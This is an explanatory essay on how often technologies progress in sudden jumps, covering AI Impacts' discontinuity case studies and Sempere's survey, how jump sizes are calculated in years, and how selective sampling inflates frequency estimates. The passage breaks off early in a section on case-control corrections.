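# How often technologies progress in sudden jumps: estimates from surveys, and the problem of selected samples

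## What counts as a sudden jump, and what its frequency is a frequency of

Estimates of how often technologies progress in sudden jumps range from 0.1% to 32%, but they hardly conflict, because they count different things. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, found at least one very large, clear jump in 32% of the trends it examined for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). In *a prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere judged that 24% of 50 technologies had shown a "big" jump, and guessed that about 10% would pass a stricter test. AI Impacts and Sempere both also put the chance of a jump in any one year at 0.1%.

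The question came out of a disagreement about AI. AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI performance would jump on the way to human-level ability, since a jump would arguably shift power more and surprise people more than steady progress would. The group studied older technologies to get a baseline, and Sempere then tried to produce a better one.

### Measuring a jump in years

A metric is one measurable quantity of a technology, such as the length of the longest bridge span or the price of a book. A trend is the record of one metric over time. A discontinuity is an advance far beyond the past trend, and its size is how many years early it came.

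Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity depends on the metric, and any one technology has many. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of injured workers and several others. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, of 1858, could carry a 98-word message in 16 hours. The fastest ships then took over a week, so the cable was an enormous jump for short messages, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

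The calculation itself is simple. In the example that AI Impacts uses, the last data point, five years ago, stood at 600 units, and progress had run at 2 units a year. Now a new development reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, which at the old rate would have taken 100 years. Only five years passed, so the advance came 95 years early:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years elapsed
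= (800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5
= 95 years

The subtraction at the end excludes jumps that only make up for a stall. Suppose the metric stayed at 600 for 100 years and then rose to 800 in a single step. The step is still worth 100 years of progress, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. The step would look dramatic on a graph, and anyone living through that last year would surely have called it sudden. AI Impacts does not count it, because the metric ended up where the old trend would have put it.

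Estimating the past rate requires the most judgement. The researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They choose the period that seems to represent the current pace and calculate the average progress between its first and last points, rather than using a line of best fit. They don't measure data points with fewer than two predecessors.

The assumed shape of the curve can change the answer. If the metric in the example had been growing by a third of a percent a year (which is 2 units a year at the 600 mark), it would have reached 800 in about 86 years, and the discontinuity would be about 81 years instead of 95. The difference can be much larger in real cases. The SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the nineteenth century, came around 400 years early if ship size is assumed to grow linearly or exponentially. But Grace notes that the size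 of British warships, which she uses as a stand-in for ships in general, had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a finite date. The Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years early relative to that curve.

Some jumps are deliberately not counted. The first scooter takes the number of scooters from zero to one, which by this arithmetic is infinitely many years of progress. Every invention makes such a jump once, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats these cases as a separate phenomenon. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) The group also excludes metrics constructed to contain a jump and metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, an example from its methodology. This rule is informal, but a frequency would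 mean very little without it, because people could find as many discontinuities as they liked by inventing metrics.

### Jumps and changes of pace

A jump is different from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Statisticians can separate the two with segmented regression, which fits one line to the data before an event and another to the data after it. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses from school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the model as:

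Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + ε

Here Y is the quantity of interest, T is time counted from the event, X is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and ε is noise. β₁ is the slope before the event, β₂ is the step at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope. Loosely, a discontinuity is a large β₂ and a change of pace is a large β₃, and an event can have either without the other.

The land speed record began rising much faster with hardly any sudden jump. Just after the first jet-propelled vehicle, it went from rising by 1.8 mph a year to rising by 164 mph a year, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single straight line through all the records. The Great Eastern, by contrast, was a huge jump in ship size with little progress after it. Grace writes that, on many measures, shipbuilders apparently took forty years to produce a larger ship.

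The Egyptian pyramids showed both a sudden jump and a change in growth rate. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres tall, compared with a previous record of 13 metres, and it was the first of five record pyramids that reached 146.5 metres in about a century. Grace thinks the change in growth rate was the more basic event and Djoser was only its start.

AI Impacts does not use regression to produce its figures and handles these situations with a rule of thumb. After one jump, the researchers still expect progress at the old rate. After two in a row, they accept that a faster period has begun and start a new trend at the third point. A lasting speed-up can therefore be counted as one or two discontinuities and then no longer counted, even though progress stays fast.

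Discontinuities coincide with changes of pace often enough to affect any estimate of how frequent jumps are. Grace found that 15 of 38 trends had a relatively sharp change of pace at some point, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She says that she made this count at a glance and that somebody should check it before relying on it. If it holds up, many of the jumps the group counted were the beginnings of speed-ups.

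### Large, moderate and robust

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it delivered 10 to 100 years of progress at the past rate all at once, and large if it delivered at least 100 years. "Substantial" covers both. AI Impacts does not record smaller jumps. For instance, it left out a 2007 jump in the ratings of chess programs, which is visible on the graph but which it estimated at only a bit over five years of progress.

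The size of a jump in years depends on how fast the technology was already improving. In AI Impacts' data on how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic, Columbus' second voyage, which averaged 5.8 knots, counts as a discontinuity of 1,465 years. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, reached about 10,000 knots but counts as a discontinuity of only about 500 years. The missile was the larger improvement by any ordinary standard, but aircraft had been getting faster for decades, so it is measured against a steep trend, whereas the trend before Columbus was almost flat.

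Of those two events, only the missile is on Grace's list of robust discontinuities, which are those that a researcher judged to be clear departures from a well-formed past trend. When the data are sparse, noisy or short, the best-guess line through them is unreliable, so it is not surprising if a new point misses the line by a century. Book production in Western Europe has data points only every fifty or hundred years, so Grace discounts all the large discontinuities the group measured in it, including one after the printing press.

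AI Impacts judged only 20 of the 88 substantial discontinuities robust under this test, and 14 both robust and large. It judged robustness by eye, with no numerical threshold, so another researcher could draw the line elsewhere. Sempere's label "big" depends even more on judgement, because he assigned it after reading about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, without counting years of progress. A "big" discontinuity in his survey is therefore not equivalent to a large one in the AI Impacts collection, though readers can easily confuse the two.

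### Four rates

A base rate is the share of a defined population, called the reference class, in which something happens. A forecaster can use it as a starting estimate for a new case. In *McKinsey Quarterly*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls asking a colleague, Seymour, how other teams had fared with a writing project like theirs. Seymour estimated that 40% had failed and that the work took seven to ten years. The other teams are the reference class, and the 40% is a base rate. People now use the term for almost any prior probability, but Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* points out that in the original examples of Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky, it always meant a statistic about a population.

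Estimates of how often sudden jumps occur tend to leave out the population the jumps are drawn from. AI Impacts at one stage called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low", having verified around five examples of more than ten years of progress. The number of metrics that could have shown such a jump but didn't was unknown, so the five examples couldn't establish a rate. The group later wrote in its methodology that it had set out to learn how easy large discontinuities are to find, not how frequent they are in a well-specified reference class.

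Choosing which class of technologies to count is also a problem. The atomic bomb is an explosive, a weapon, a product of new physics and a twentieth-century technology, and jumps may be common in one of these classes and rare in another.

The published figures answer four separate questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of technologies ever show a jump? | 24% a "big" one, perhaps 10% a large and robust one (Sempere) |
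| What share of trends ever show a jump? | 32% a large and robust one (AI Impacts) |
| How many jumps occur per year? | About 0.001 large and robust ones, or 0.1% a year (AI Impacts; Sempere) |
| What share of all progress arrives in jumps? | 14%, in large and robust ones (AI Impacts) |

Counting technologies is different from counting trends, because one technology can have many trends and one event can make several of them jump. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events. Anyone can define arbitrarily many similar trends, so Grace prefers to count events when she wants an absolute number, and uses the number of trends that jumped only as a fraction of the trends considered.

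The word "ever" in the table covers an unstated length of time. Suppose, unrealistically, that every trend has a 0.1% chance of a jump each year. The chance of at least one jump in n years is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 3% over 30 years and 26% over 300. Two researchers studying identical technologies could therefore report shares that differ by a factor of nearly nine, only because one had longer records. Any reported share of trends or technologies needs to include its exposure, meaning the total years during which a jump could have shown up.

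The yearly figure looks like the firmest of the four because two investigations agree on it, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since one of the estimates involves so much guesswork. AI Impacts divided the number of large, robust jumps in each trend by that trend's length in years, then averaged the results. Pooling the years of every metric instead gives a rate of around 0.02%, according to the group, because a few trends start with thousands of years of poor data. Sempere multiplied two rough numbers, a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large and robust jump and a 1% chance per year if it does. To get the 10%, he assumed that a third of his "big" cases would survive a closer look, which gives 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, and he rounded up.

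Jumps can occur at a rate of 0.1% a year and still supply 14% of all progress, because each one is so large. Suppose a metric gains 1 unit a year for 860 years and, on one occasion, gains another 140 units at once. It has had one jump in 860 years, or about 0.1% a year, and that jump supplied 140 of its 1,000 units, or 14%. Among trends with at least one large, robust jump, AI Impacts found that the average share of progress from jumps was 38%. The 0.1% is the right starting point for estimating whether next year will bring a jump, but someone who is sure that a certain level of performance will arrive, and wonders only whether it will arrive suddenly, should start from the 14%.

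## Targeted search: the AI Impacts collection of case studies

AI Impacts found its cases by asking people which technologies had progressed suddenly. Between 2015 and 2019 its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions, many of them from a Facebook question, a Quora question, private conversations and a bounty offered on the group's website. They also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes and noted the subjects, and they found further candidates while working on earlier ones. Around fifty of the suggestions were still unexamined or only partly examined when the group described its methods.

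The group also put the search on a public list of research projects for others to try. Sempere took it up before his survey of 50 technologies, and his *Discontinuous Progress* covers ship size and the time it takes to travel around the world.

### From a suggestion to a measurement

Some suggestions named an invention and others a trend, such as building heights, so the researchers had to turn each one into metrics. In their example, if somebody told them that fishing hooks had become radically stronger in 1997, they might look for data on the strength of hooks, annual spending on hooks, and how many fish a single hook could catch. They preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and metrics with easily found data, and they left out many suggestions because they found no relevant data. They also avoided counting near-copies. If they had found a jump in explosive power per gram,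 they would not also count explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb.

Some of the data came from ready-made datasets, and the researchers pieced together the rest. They recorded the best performance they were confident of, so if the record in 1909 was somewhere between 10 and 12, they entered 10. A low entry makes the next advance look bigger, and they might add a note where that mattered. If they knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015.

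Gaps in the record are most serious just before an apparent jump, because they can make steady progress look sudden. For instance, AI Impacts found no transatlantic speed records in the fifteen years before Concorde's crossing of 1973. But the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, was much slower than Concorde, and the aircraft dated from 1965. Even if the researchers had missed a flight at that speed in 1965, Concorde would still have been about twenty years early. They did not measure discontinuities for the centuries between Columbus and 1841, because their source for that period, a database of over 36,000 slave voyages, gave them only three record crossings, all suspicious outliers.

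The researchers then fitted a past rate of progress at every data point, based on the trend up to then. Suppose a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply. For a data point in 1992, the researchers might take the past trend to be a straight line since 1967 instead of an exponential curve since 1900. They usually treated a trend as linear if it did not curve upwards, and leaned towards exponential if they were unsure. They then calculated how many years early each point came and kept those that were more than ten years early.

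The last step was judging robustness, which can be stricter than a mechanical test. AI Impacts lists eight discontinuities in record bridge spans and reports that five remain discontinuities when one extends the trend slightly differently. Grace thought only the George Washington Bridge was clearly out of line with what came before.

### What the search found

The results on the project page are as follows:

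| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38, in about 21 areas |
| Discontinuities of at least ten years | 88 |
| Large ones (at least 100 years) | 39 |
| Robust ones | 20 |
| Both large and robust | 14 |
| Trends with any discontinuity | 20 (53%) |
| Trends with a large discontinuity | 15 (39%) |
| Trends with a large and robust discontinuity | 12 (32%) |
| Average share of new data points that were large, robust discontinuities | 1.4% |
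| Average share of progress from large, robust discontinuities | 14% |

Grace's blog post about the results differs in places from the project page. She gives 37 trends at the start of the post and 38 at the end, and she gives "eight or eleven" discontinuities for two trends in the size of British warships, where the project page has six and eleven. The table uses the figures from the project page, which describes the data more fully. With 37 trends, the share would still round to 32% (12 out of 37).

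Grace writes that she has corrected enough errors that she can't imagine none remain. She would not be surprised if the list of events behind the large, robust discontinuities changed by one or two, but she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

The 88 discontinuities were very unevenly spread. Eighteen trends had none, and fourteen had at least two. The two warship trends had 17 between them, and four trends in the heights of buildings and other structures had five to eight each, so those six trends accounted for between 37 and 49 of the total.

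The number of discontinuities also varied with the type of metric. AI Impacts classed 16 of the trends as "product features", meaning desirable qualities of a usable thing that are far from its whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends contained 73 of the 88 discontinuities, or 4.6 each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Three metrics came close to measuring a technology's overall value, including costs, and none of them showed a jump. But that is a very small sample, and Grace points out that these trends were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed one.

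A possible explanation is that people work hardest on the things they care about most. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that where people search hard for improvements, they find many small ones, so progress is smooth. On this view, a metric such as ship size can jump because shipbuilders usually aim for something else, like profit.

### The ten events

Ten events produced all 14 of the large and robust discontinuities:

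| Event | Year | Metric | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
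| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

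Some of these events count more than once. The *Great Eastern* set records in two measures of ship size, and the transatlantic flight set records in two measures of speed. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, because the trends for the tallest structure ever, the tallest freestanding structure ever and the tallest freestanding structure at the time contain the same data until much later in history. It therefore accounts for three of the twelve trends behind the 32%.

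The list of ten leaves out some very large jumps, including the Eiffel Tower, which was about 10,000 years ahead of the trends for the tallest structure ever built, a larger jump than that of nuclear weapons. In the more than four thousand years before it, nobody had built anything more than 20% taller than the tallest pyramid, so it is hard to say what the trend was in 1889.

The causes of the ten events seem to have little in common. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians by shelling the city from 75 miles away. It could send a projectile 42 kilometres up, but its payload was small and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building. The George Washington Bridge relied on a new theory of bridge design, which allowed its deck to be about 350 times as long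 as it was thick, when the ratio for most long suspension bridges was 60. As far as Grace can tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. The ship ran at a loss for years before it was sold to new owners, who used it to lay the second telegraph cable.

### Nuclear weapons

The relative effectiveness factor of an explosive is the weight of TNT needed to produce the same effect as one unit of weight of the explosive. Over about a thousand years this factor rose from around 0.5 to around 2. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a factor of about 4,500.

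AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump to nuclear weapons equalled around 7,000 years of progress if the earlier trend was exponential. A linear trend gives over 3,000 years, as does an exponential one that excludes early gunpowder. The list of older explosives has gaps, but the early explosives on it all had factors of around 1 to 3, so a missing one would be unlikely to change the result. The comparison also uses the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive filling of conventional ones, which makes the jump look slightly smaller than it was.

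The same weapons gave no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Nuclear explosive cost about $16,800 for the equivalent of a ton of TNT, or $111,000 counting each bomb's share of the Manhattan Project's cost, divided among the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. These numbers are rough, because the lower nuclear figure relies on the pilot telling an admiral just before take-off that the bomb cost about $25 million, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb.

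AI Impacts thinks the more direct cause of the nuclear jump was the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and in atomic nuclei. People often attribute the jump to the chain reaction, which starts only once there is enough fissile material in one place. The speed of the project must have helped too. A few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally thought them impossible, and as soon as governments took the idea seriously, they considered it worth a significant fraction of GDP.

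### The first non-stop transatlantic flight

Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across the Atlantic in June 1919. They took around 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Aircraft had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, which ocean liners reached as an average in 1909. If the plane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Grace adds that comparing top speeds with top speeds, or averages with averages, would be fairer and would probably show no lead. But the plane could fly only a few hundred feet at a time. Planes couldn't set a transatlantic record until they had a range of about 1,600 miles, and by then they were far faster than ships, so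 sixteen years of steady progress in aviation appeared in the record in a single day.

The intercontinental ballistic missile followed much the same pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to coast the rest of the way. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The previous record was under 300 knots, so any missile with enough range was bound to break it by a huge margin unless planes had caught up first. Grace thinks that someone following the growth in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump, so a discontinuity in one metric may be predictable from other metrics.

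### The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first one discovered, mercury in 1911, superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C). By the mid-1980s the record temperature was still under 30 kelvin, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled out anything much higher.

In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 K. It broke the supposed limit, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and the trend had been uneven enough that Grace does not count the jump as robust. A related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K the following year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the previous rate of progress as 0.41 K a year, so the calculation is:

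(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

Another material reached 105 K later in 1987. At 0.41 K a year, the extra 12 K would have equaled about 29 years of progress. It counts as only 10 years because the researchers recalculate the past rate at every point, and YBa2Cu3O7 had already raised that rate. A large jump therefore makes the next jumps harder to detect, at least for a while.

### Penicillin and Whitney's cotton gin

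Penicillin was an obvious candidate, and the researchers looked for its effect on syphilis, one of the main diseases doctors used it to treat. They found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. The biggest departure from the trend was a five-year jump in about 1940. That was too early for penicillin to have caused it, since by June 1942 the United States had made only enough to treat ten patients. AI Impacts calls this strange and says it may have misunderstood something.

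Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest change in any one year equaled only four years of progress. The researchers had no case numbers from before 1941, so they were comparing penicillin with a trend that covered about three years.

Penicillin did not clearly cure more of the patients who completed treatment, either. A 1962 medical review gives success rates of over 90% for the older treatment with arsenic and bismuth and about 85% for early penicillin, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. But the older treatment took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients got a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly all patients could finish it.

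Penicillin was a huge improvement, but it may not have been far ahead of the trend, because treatment was already improving fast. The arsenic drug Salvarsan had replaced mercury only around 1910, and mercury treatment could last for years, killed many patients and was not obviously helpful. Nobody has quantified these burdens of treatment, and the researchers offer their conclusion only as a tentative guess.

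Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 did register as a jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that it was 10 to 25 years early in the weight of cotton that one person could gin in a day. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to have been over a thousand years early, but they could easily have been ordinary steps in a series of machines that left no record, so Grace counts none of the three jumps as robust. She also found that American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and that people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

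Better data may be hard to get. According to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, an abstract for a conference poster, very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, rather than its part in the cotton boom and the growth of slavery.

Fame was a poor guide to whether a technology had jumped, though Grace's impression is that it is not entirely useless, since the atomic bomb was a jump and is famous. An invention can change the world by improving gradually, or by becoming cheap and pleasant enough for people to use, and neither necessarily appears as a jump on a graph of performance.

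### How much depends on the curve

The size of Royal Navy ships is the clearest example of how the number of discontinuities depends on the growth curve one expects. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* covers the navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876. It finds eleven moderate discontinuities in tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and six in displacement (the ship's weight) if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth.

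The formula for a hyperbola shows why the *Great Eastern* also shrinks, from about 400 years to 11 or 13. In its simplest form it is:

size = k ÷ (T − t)

Here t is the year, T is the year in which the curve goes to infinity, and k is a constant. The curve reaches every size, however large, before year T. The warship data put T about a decade after the *Great Eastern*'s launch in 1858, so no ship launched that year could have been much more than a decade ahead of the curve, even one a thousand times larger. The *Great Eastern* was about as discontinuous as this curve allows. It weighed roughly five times as much as any earlier ship, but measuring the jump in years doesn't capture its size when the curve is about to become vertical.

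Warships are also a somewhat doubtful comparison, since the *Great Eastern* was a passenger ship and the researchers had no long record for ships in general. But three years earlier, the largest ship of any kind was only about 4% bigger than the largest warship, so the overall trend cannot have been much steeper than the trend for warships.

The hyperbola fits the older ships well, but it predicts infinitely large ships by around 1870. AI Impacts' rule of using only straight lines and exponentials helps here, because someone free to choose a curve afterwards could draw a smooth one through almost any jump. But the rule also produces a string of jumps whenever a metric accelerates faster than an exponential, so the 17 warship jumps, nearly a fifth of the collection, are poor evidence of sudden progress. The headline result is less sensitive to the choice of curve. If the *Great Eastern* no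 longer counts as a large discontinuity, the share of trends with a large and robust discontinuity falls from 12 in 38 to 10 in 38, or 26%.

The number of discontinuities in land speed records also depends on the curve fitted to them. AI Impacts finds none when it fits one straight line, but four, of between 12 and 25 years, when it fits several shorter lines. For nuclear weapons, by contrast, every curve AI Impacts tried gave a discontinuity of thousands of years.

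Grace reports discontinuities in all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others. The 20 trends that kept one shape throughout were about half as likely to have any. A real jump could change a trend's apparent shape, but a badly chosen curve could also make a jump appear where there was none, and these counts don't show which explanation is right.

### Jumps and faster growth

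The superconductors illustrate well the link Grace noticed between discontinuities and changes of pace. After YBa2Cu3O7, the record temperature rose by 5.7 K a year, compared with 0.41 K before. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, was 19 years early when it set the airspeed record in 1956, and the record then rose by 129 mph a year, up from 16 mph. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that explosives also kept improving, with the best ones 5 million times as powerful as TNT by 1960, compared with 4,500 times in 1945.

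Grace concludes that if the pattern is real, anyone who sees a discontinuity should expect more fast progress than usual to follow. But the method may produce some of the pattern. When growth speeds up and the data points are far apart, the first point of the faster period will lie well above the old trend, and the researchers will record it as a jump even if progress was smooth in between.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. After the burst of pyramid building that began with Djoser, nobody built anything taller than those pyramids for nearly four thousand years. Soon after the printing press arrived, the number of books produced in Western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, but the jump at that time was not much bigger than those in nearby centuries.

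### An upper bound, and a change of mind

AI Impacts warns that 32% is at best a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary trend contains a large, robust discontinuity somewhere in a stretch of its history. The researchers chose trends that they thought might contain one, so the share should be higher than among trends in general. But they note that it could also be too low, because they examined some trends over only a short period, such as the performance of optical fibre from 1975 to 2000, and may have missed jumps in other years. The bound is loose partly because these two errors have opposite effects, and the collection contains no unselected trends from which to estimate the size of either.

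Grace nevertheless ended up thinking that discontinuities were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". Early in the project, people offered few promising suggestions, and many of those turned out not to be discontinuous, which she took as a sign that jumps were rare. Later the group received better suggestions and also found many jumps where it wasn't particularly looking. She decided that the early difficulty was due more to a poor search than to the rarity of jumps.

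Her other reason is that the group's methods had become more systematic and now detected many jumps the researchers would not have noticed by eye. This is a weaker reason to change one's mind, as she partly admits when she says it is less clear how important these cases are. Most are non-robust, meaning the past trend was too vague for the jump to be surprising.

If Grace's first reason is right and the researchers were bad at picking out trends with jumps, their sample was less distorted than they feared, and the true share could be fairly close to 32%. But they mostly examined product features, which were by far the jumpiest kind of metric, and Grace takes this as some evidence that they did manage to target trends with jumps. She adds that product features may be easier to measure, which would have made the researchers more likely both to choose them and to find jumps in them.

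## What a selected sample can say about frequency

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it examined. How far this overstates the share among trends in general depends on how good the researchers were at picking trends with jumps. Call a trend discontinuous if it contains at least one large and robust discontinuity, and continuous if it doesn't. The argument then needs three quantities:

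- q is the share of discontinuous trends in the sample.
- p is the share of discontinuous trends in the population.
- r is how many times likelier a discontinuous trend was to enter the sample than a continuous one.

Suppose there are 1,000 trends and 100 of them are discontinuous, so p is 10%. Researchers pick up 5% of the discontinuous trends and 1% of the others, so r is 5. Their sample has 5 discontinuous trends and 9 continuous ones, so q is 36%. That is more than three times the true share, even though the researchers measured every trend correctly.

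Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

q = rp ÷ (rp + 1 − p)

The top of the fraction represents the discontinuous trends that enter the sample, and the bottom represents all the trends that do. The chance of picking a continuous trend would appear in every term, so it cancels out. Rearranging to find p gives:

q(1 − p) = rp(1 − q)
q = p(q + r(1 − q))
p = q ÷ (q + r(1 − q))

With q at 32%, the results are:

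| r | p |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 4% |

The value of r can't be determined from the collection, because every row of the table would have produced the same 32%. Measuring the selected trends more carefully, or adding more trends chosen in the same way, would improve the estimate of q but leave r as uncertain as before. If the 38 trends were independent, sampling error would put q between about 19% and 47%. Ten times as many trends with the same share would narrow that range to between 27% and 36%, but p could still be 4% or 32%.

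AI Impacts (2019) thought its set was likely to be "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities, which suggests that r is well above 1. Grace's later view that the group had searched poorly suggests a lower r. Neither impression is precise enough to choose between an r of 3 and an r of 10. The group's page on AGI calls jumps of more than about ten years rare. Even though 53% of the trends in the set had a jump of some recorded size, that doesn't refute the claim, because correcting for an r of 10 would lower the share to 10%.

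### Five stages of selection

The route from all technologies to the final list had five stages:

1. All technologies.
2. Candidates that somebody suggested because they might be discontinuous.
3. Strong candidates, which still seemed worth investigating after some brief research.
4. Discontinuities, where the data showed more than ten years of unexpected progress.
5. Large and robust discontinuities.

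There were around ninety suggestions at stage 2, and the researchers measured 38 trends at stage 3. Of those 38 trends, 20 reached stage 4 and 12 reached stage 5, which gives the 32%. The number of suggestions can't be compared directly with the number of trends, because one suggestion could lead to several trends or to none.

Most of the selection happened before stage 3, and nobody counted what was left out in those earlier stages. The effects of successive rounds of selection multiply. If a jump made a technology three times as likely to be suggested, and then twice as likely to survive the brief research, r would be 6 and p about 7%. Choosing the metric that looked most likely to contain a jump could raise r further.

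The 32% figure may not even hold for the ninety suggestions. AI Impacts had no formal procedure for choosing its case studies, and if it started with the most promising suggestions, jumps would be less common among the fifty or so it never finished.

Sempere's survey covers the earlier stages, roughly from 1 to 3. He started with a Wikipedia list of technologies and judged from brief reading which ones had jumped. Multiplying the two shares, 24% and 32%, gives about 8%. But this assumes that his "big" cases resemble AI Impacts' strong candidates and that there were no large, robust jumps among the technologies he passed over. It also mixes technologies with trends.

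### When 32% is an upper bound

Leaving sampling error aside, the upper bound that AI Impacts suggested would hold if r were at least 1, the histories were complete, and the researchers had missed no jumps in them.

The condition on r is probably met, since the researchers were looking for jumps. But they also needed good data, and if the technologies that jump are often new, secret or badly documented, this requirement would have excluded more discontinuous trends than continuous ones. It seems unlikely, though not impossible, that this effect outweighed the deliberate search and brought r below 1.

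Missed jumps are a more serious problem for the bound. Suppose the researchers recorded half of the discontinuous trends in their sample as continuous because the records were too short or the data too poor. The true share in the sample would then be 64% instead of 32%. With an r of 3, the share in the population would be 37%, which is above the supposed upper bound. With an r of 5, it would be 26%, and the bound would hold. False alarms would instead make q too high.

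Incomplete histories can inflate the number of jumps per year. When the researchers gathered their own data, they searched until they had found most of what was readily available, or had at least been thorough about the periods that mattered for a possible discontinuity. That is a sensible way to check a suspected jump, but if the record leaves out many of the uneventful years around it, the count of jumps is divided by too few years.

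The choice of where to end a record can also mislead. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives the example of Albert Hirschman, who argued that Chile's competing political groups would eventually learn that inflation was futile. His data ended in 1961, after two years of low inflation. Data up to 1972 showed no sign that anybody had learned this, and the two years turned out to be unusual. A technology trend that someone suggests just after a striking advance has much the same problem.

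### Selecting on the outcome

Political scientists call this kind of sampling "selection on the dependent variable", where the dependent variable is whatever the researcher wants to explain. To show what can go wrong, Geddes tested a popular explanation of economic growth. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly while their governments repressed or co-opted organised labour. Many concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow.

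Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes) to 4 (illegal or fully controlled unions, no effective right to strike, or severe violence against workers). She compared the scores with growth in GNP per person from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7% across a much larger set of developing countries, where growth tended to be slightly lower when repression was higher. Geddes controlled for nothing else, so she doesn't claim to have disproved the theory that repression helps growth, but the larger sample doesn't show the pattern that had made the theory look convincing.

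The East Asian sample would favor fast growth even if nobody chose the countries for it. East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year over the period and African ones by 1.0%, so choosing by region was nearly the same as choosing by growth. AI Impacts selected cases in both ways. It searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, which is like choosing countries because they grew fast. It also studied many product features, such as the size of a ship, which is more like choosing East Asia, since those metrics turned out to have far more jumps than the others.

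Geddes's remedy is to decide which cases a claim covers and then examine all of them or a random selection. For technologies, this would mean starting from a list that somebody drew up without thinking about jumps, choosing metrics by a fixed rule, and collecting a full history for each. Such lists are easy to find, but AI Impacts found that good data for the histories are rarely available. Researchers who dropped every technology without good data would have a selected sample again.

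### Correcting for the selection

Random samples are inefficient for studying rare events. If 4% of technologies jump, a random sample of 100 would contain only about four jumps. A case-control study avoids this by collecting all or many of the cases where the event happened, plus a random sample of those where it didn't.

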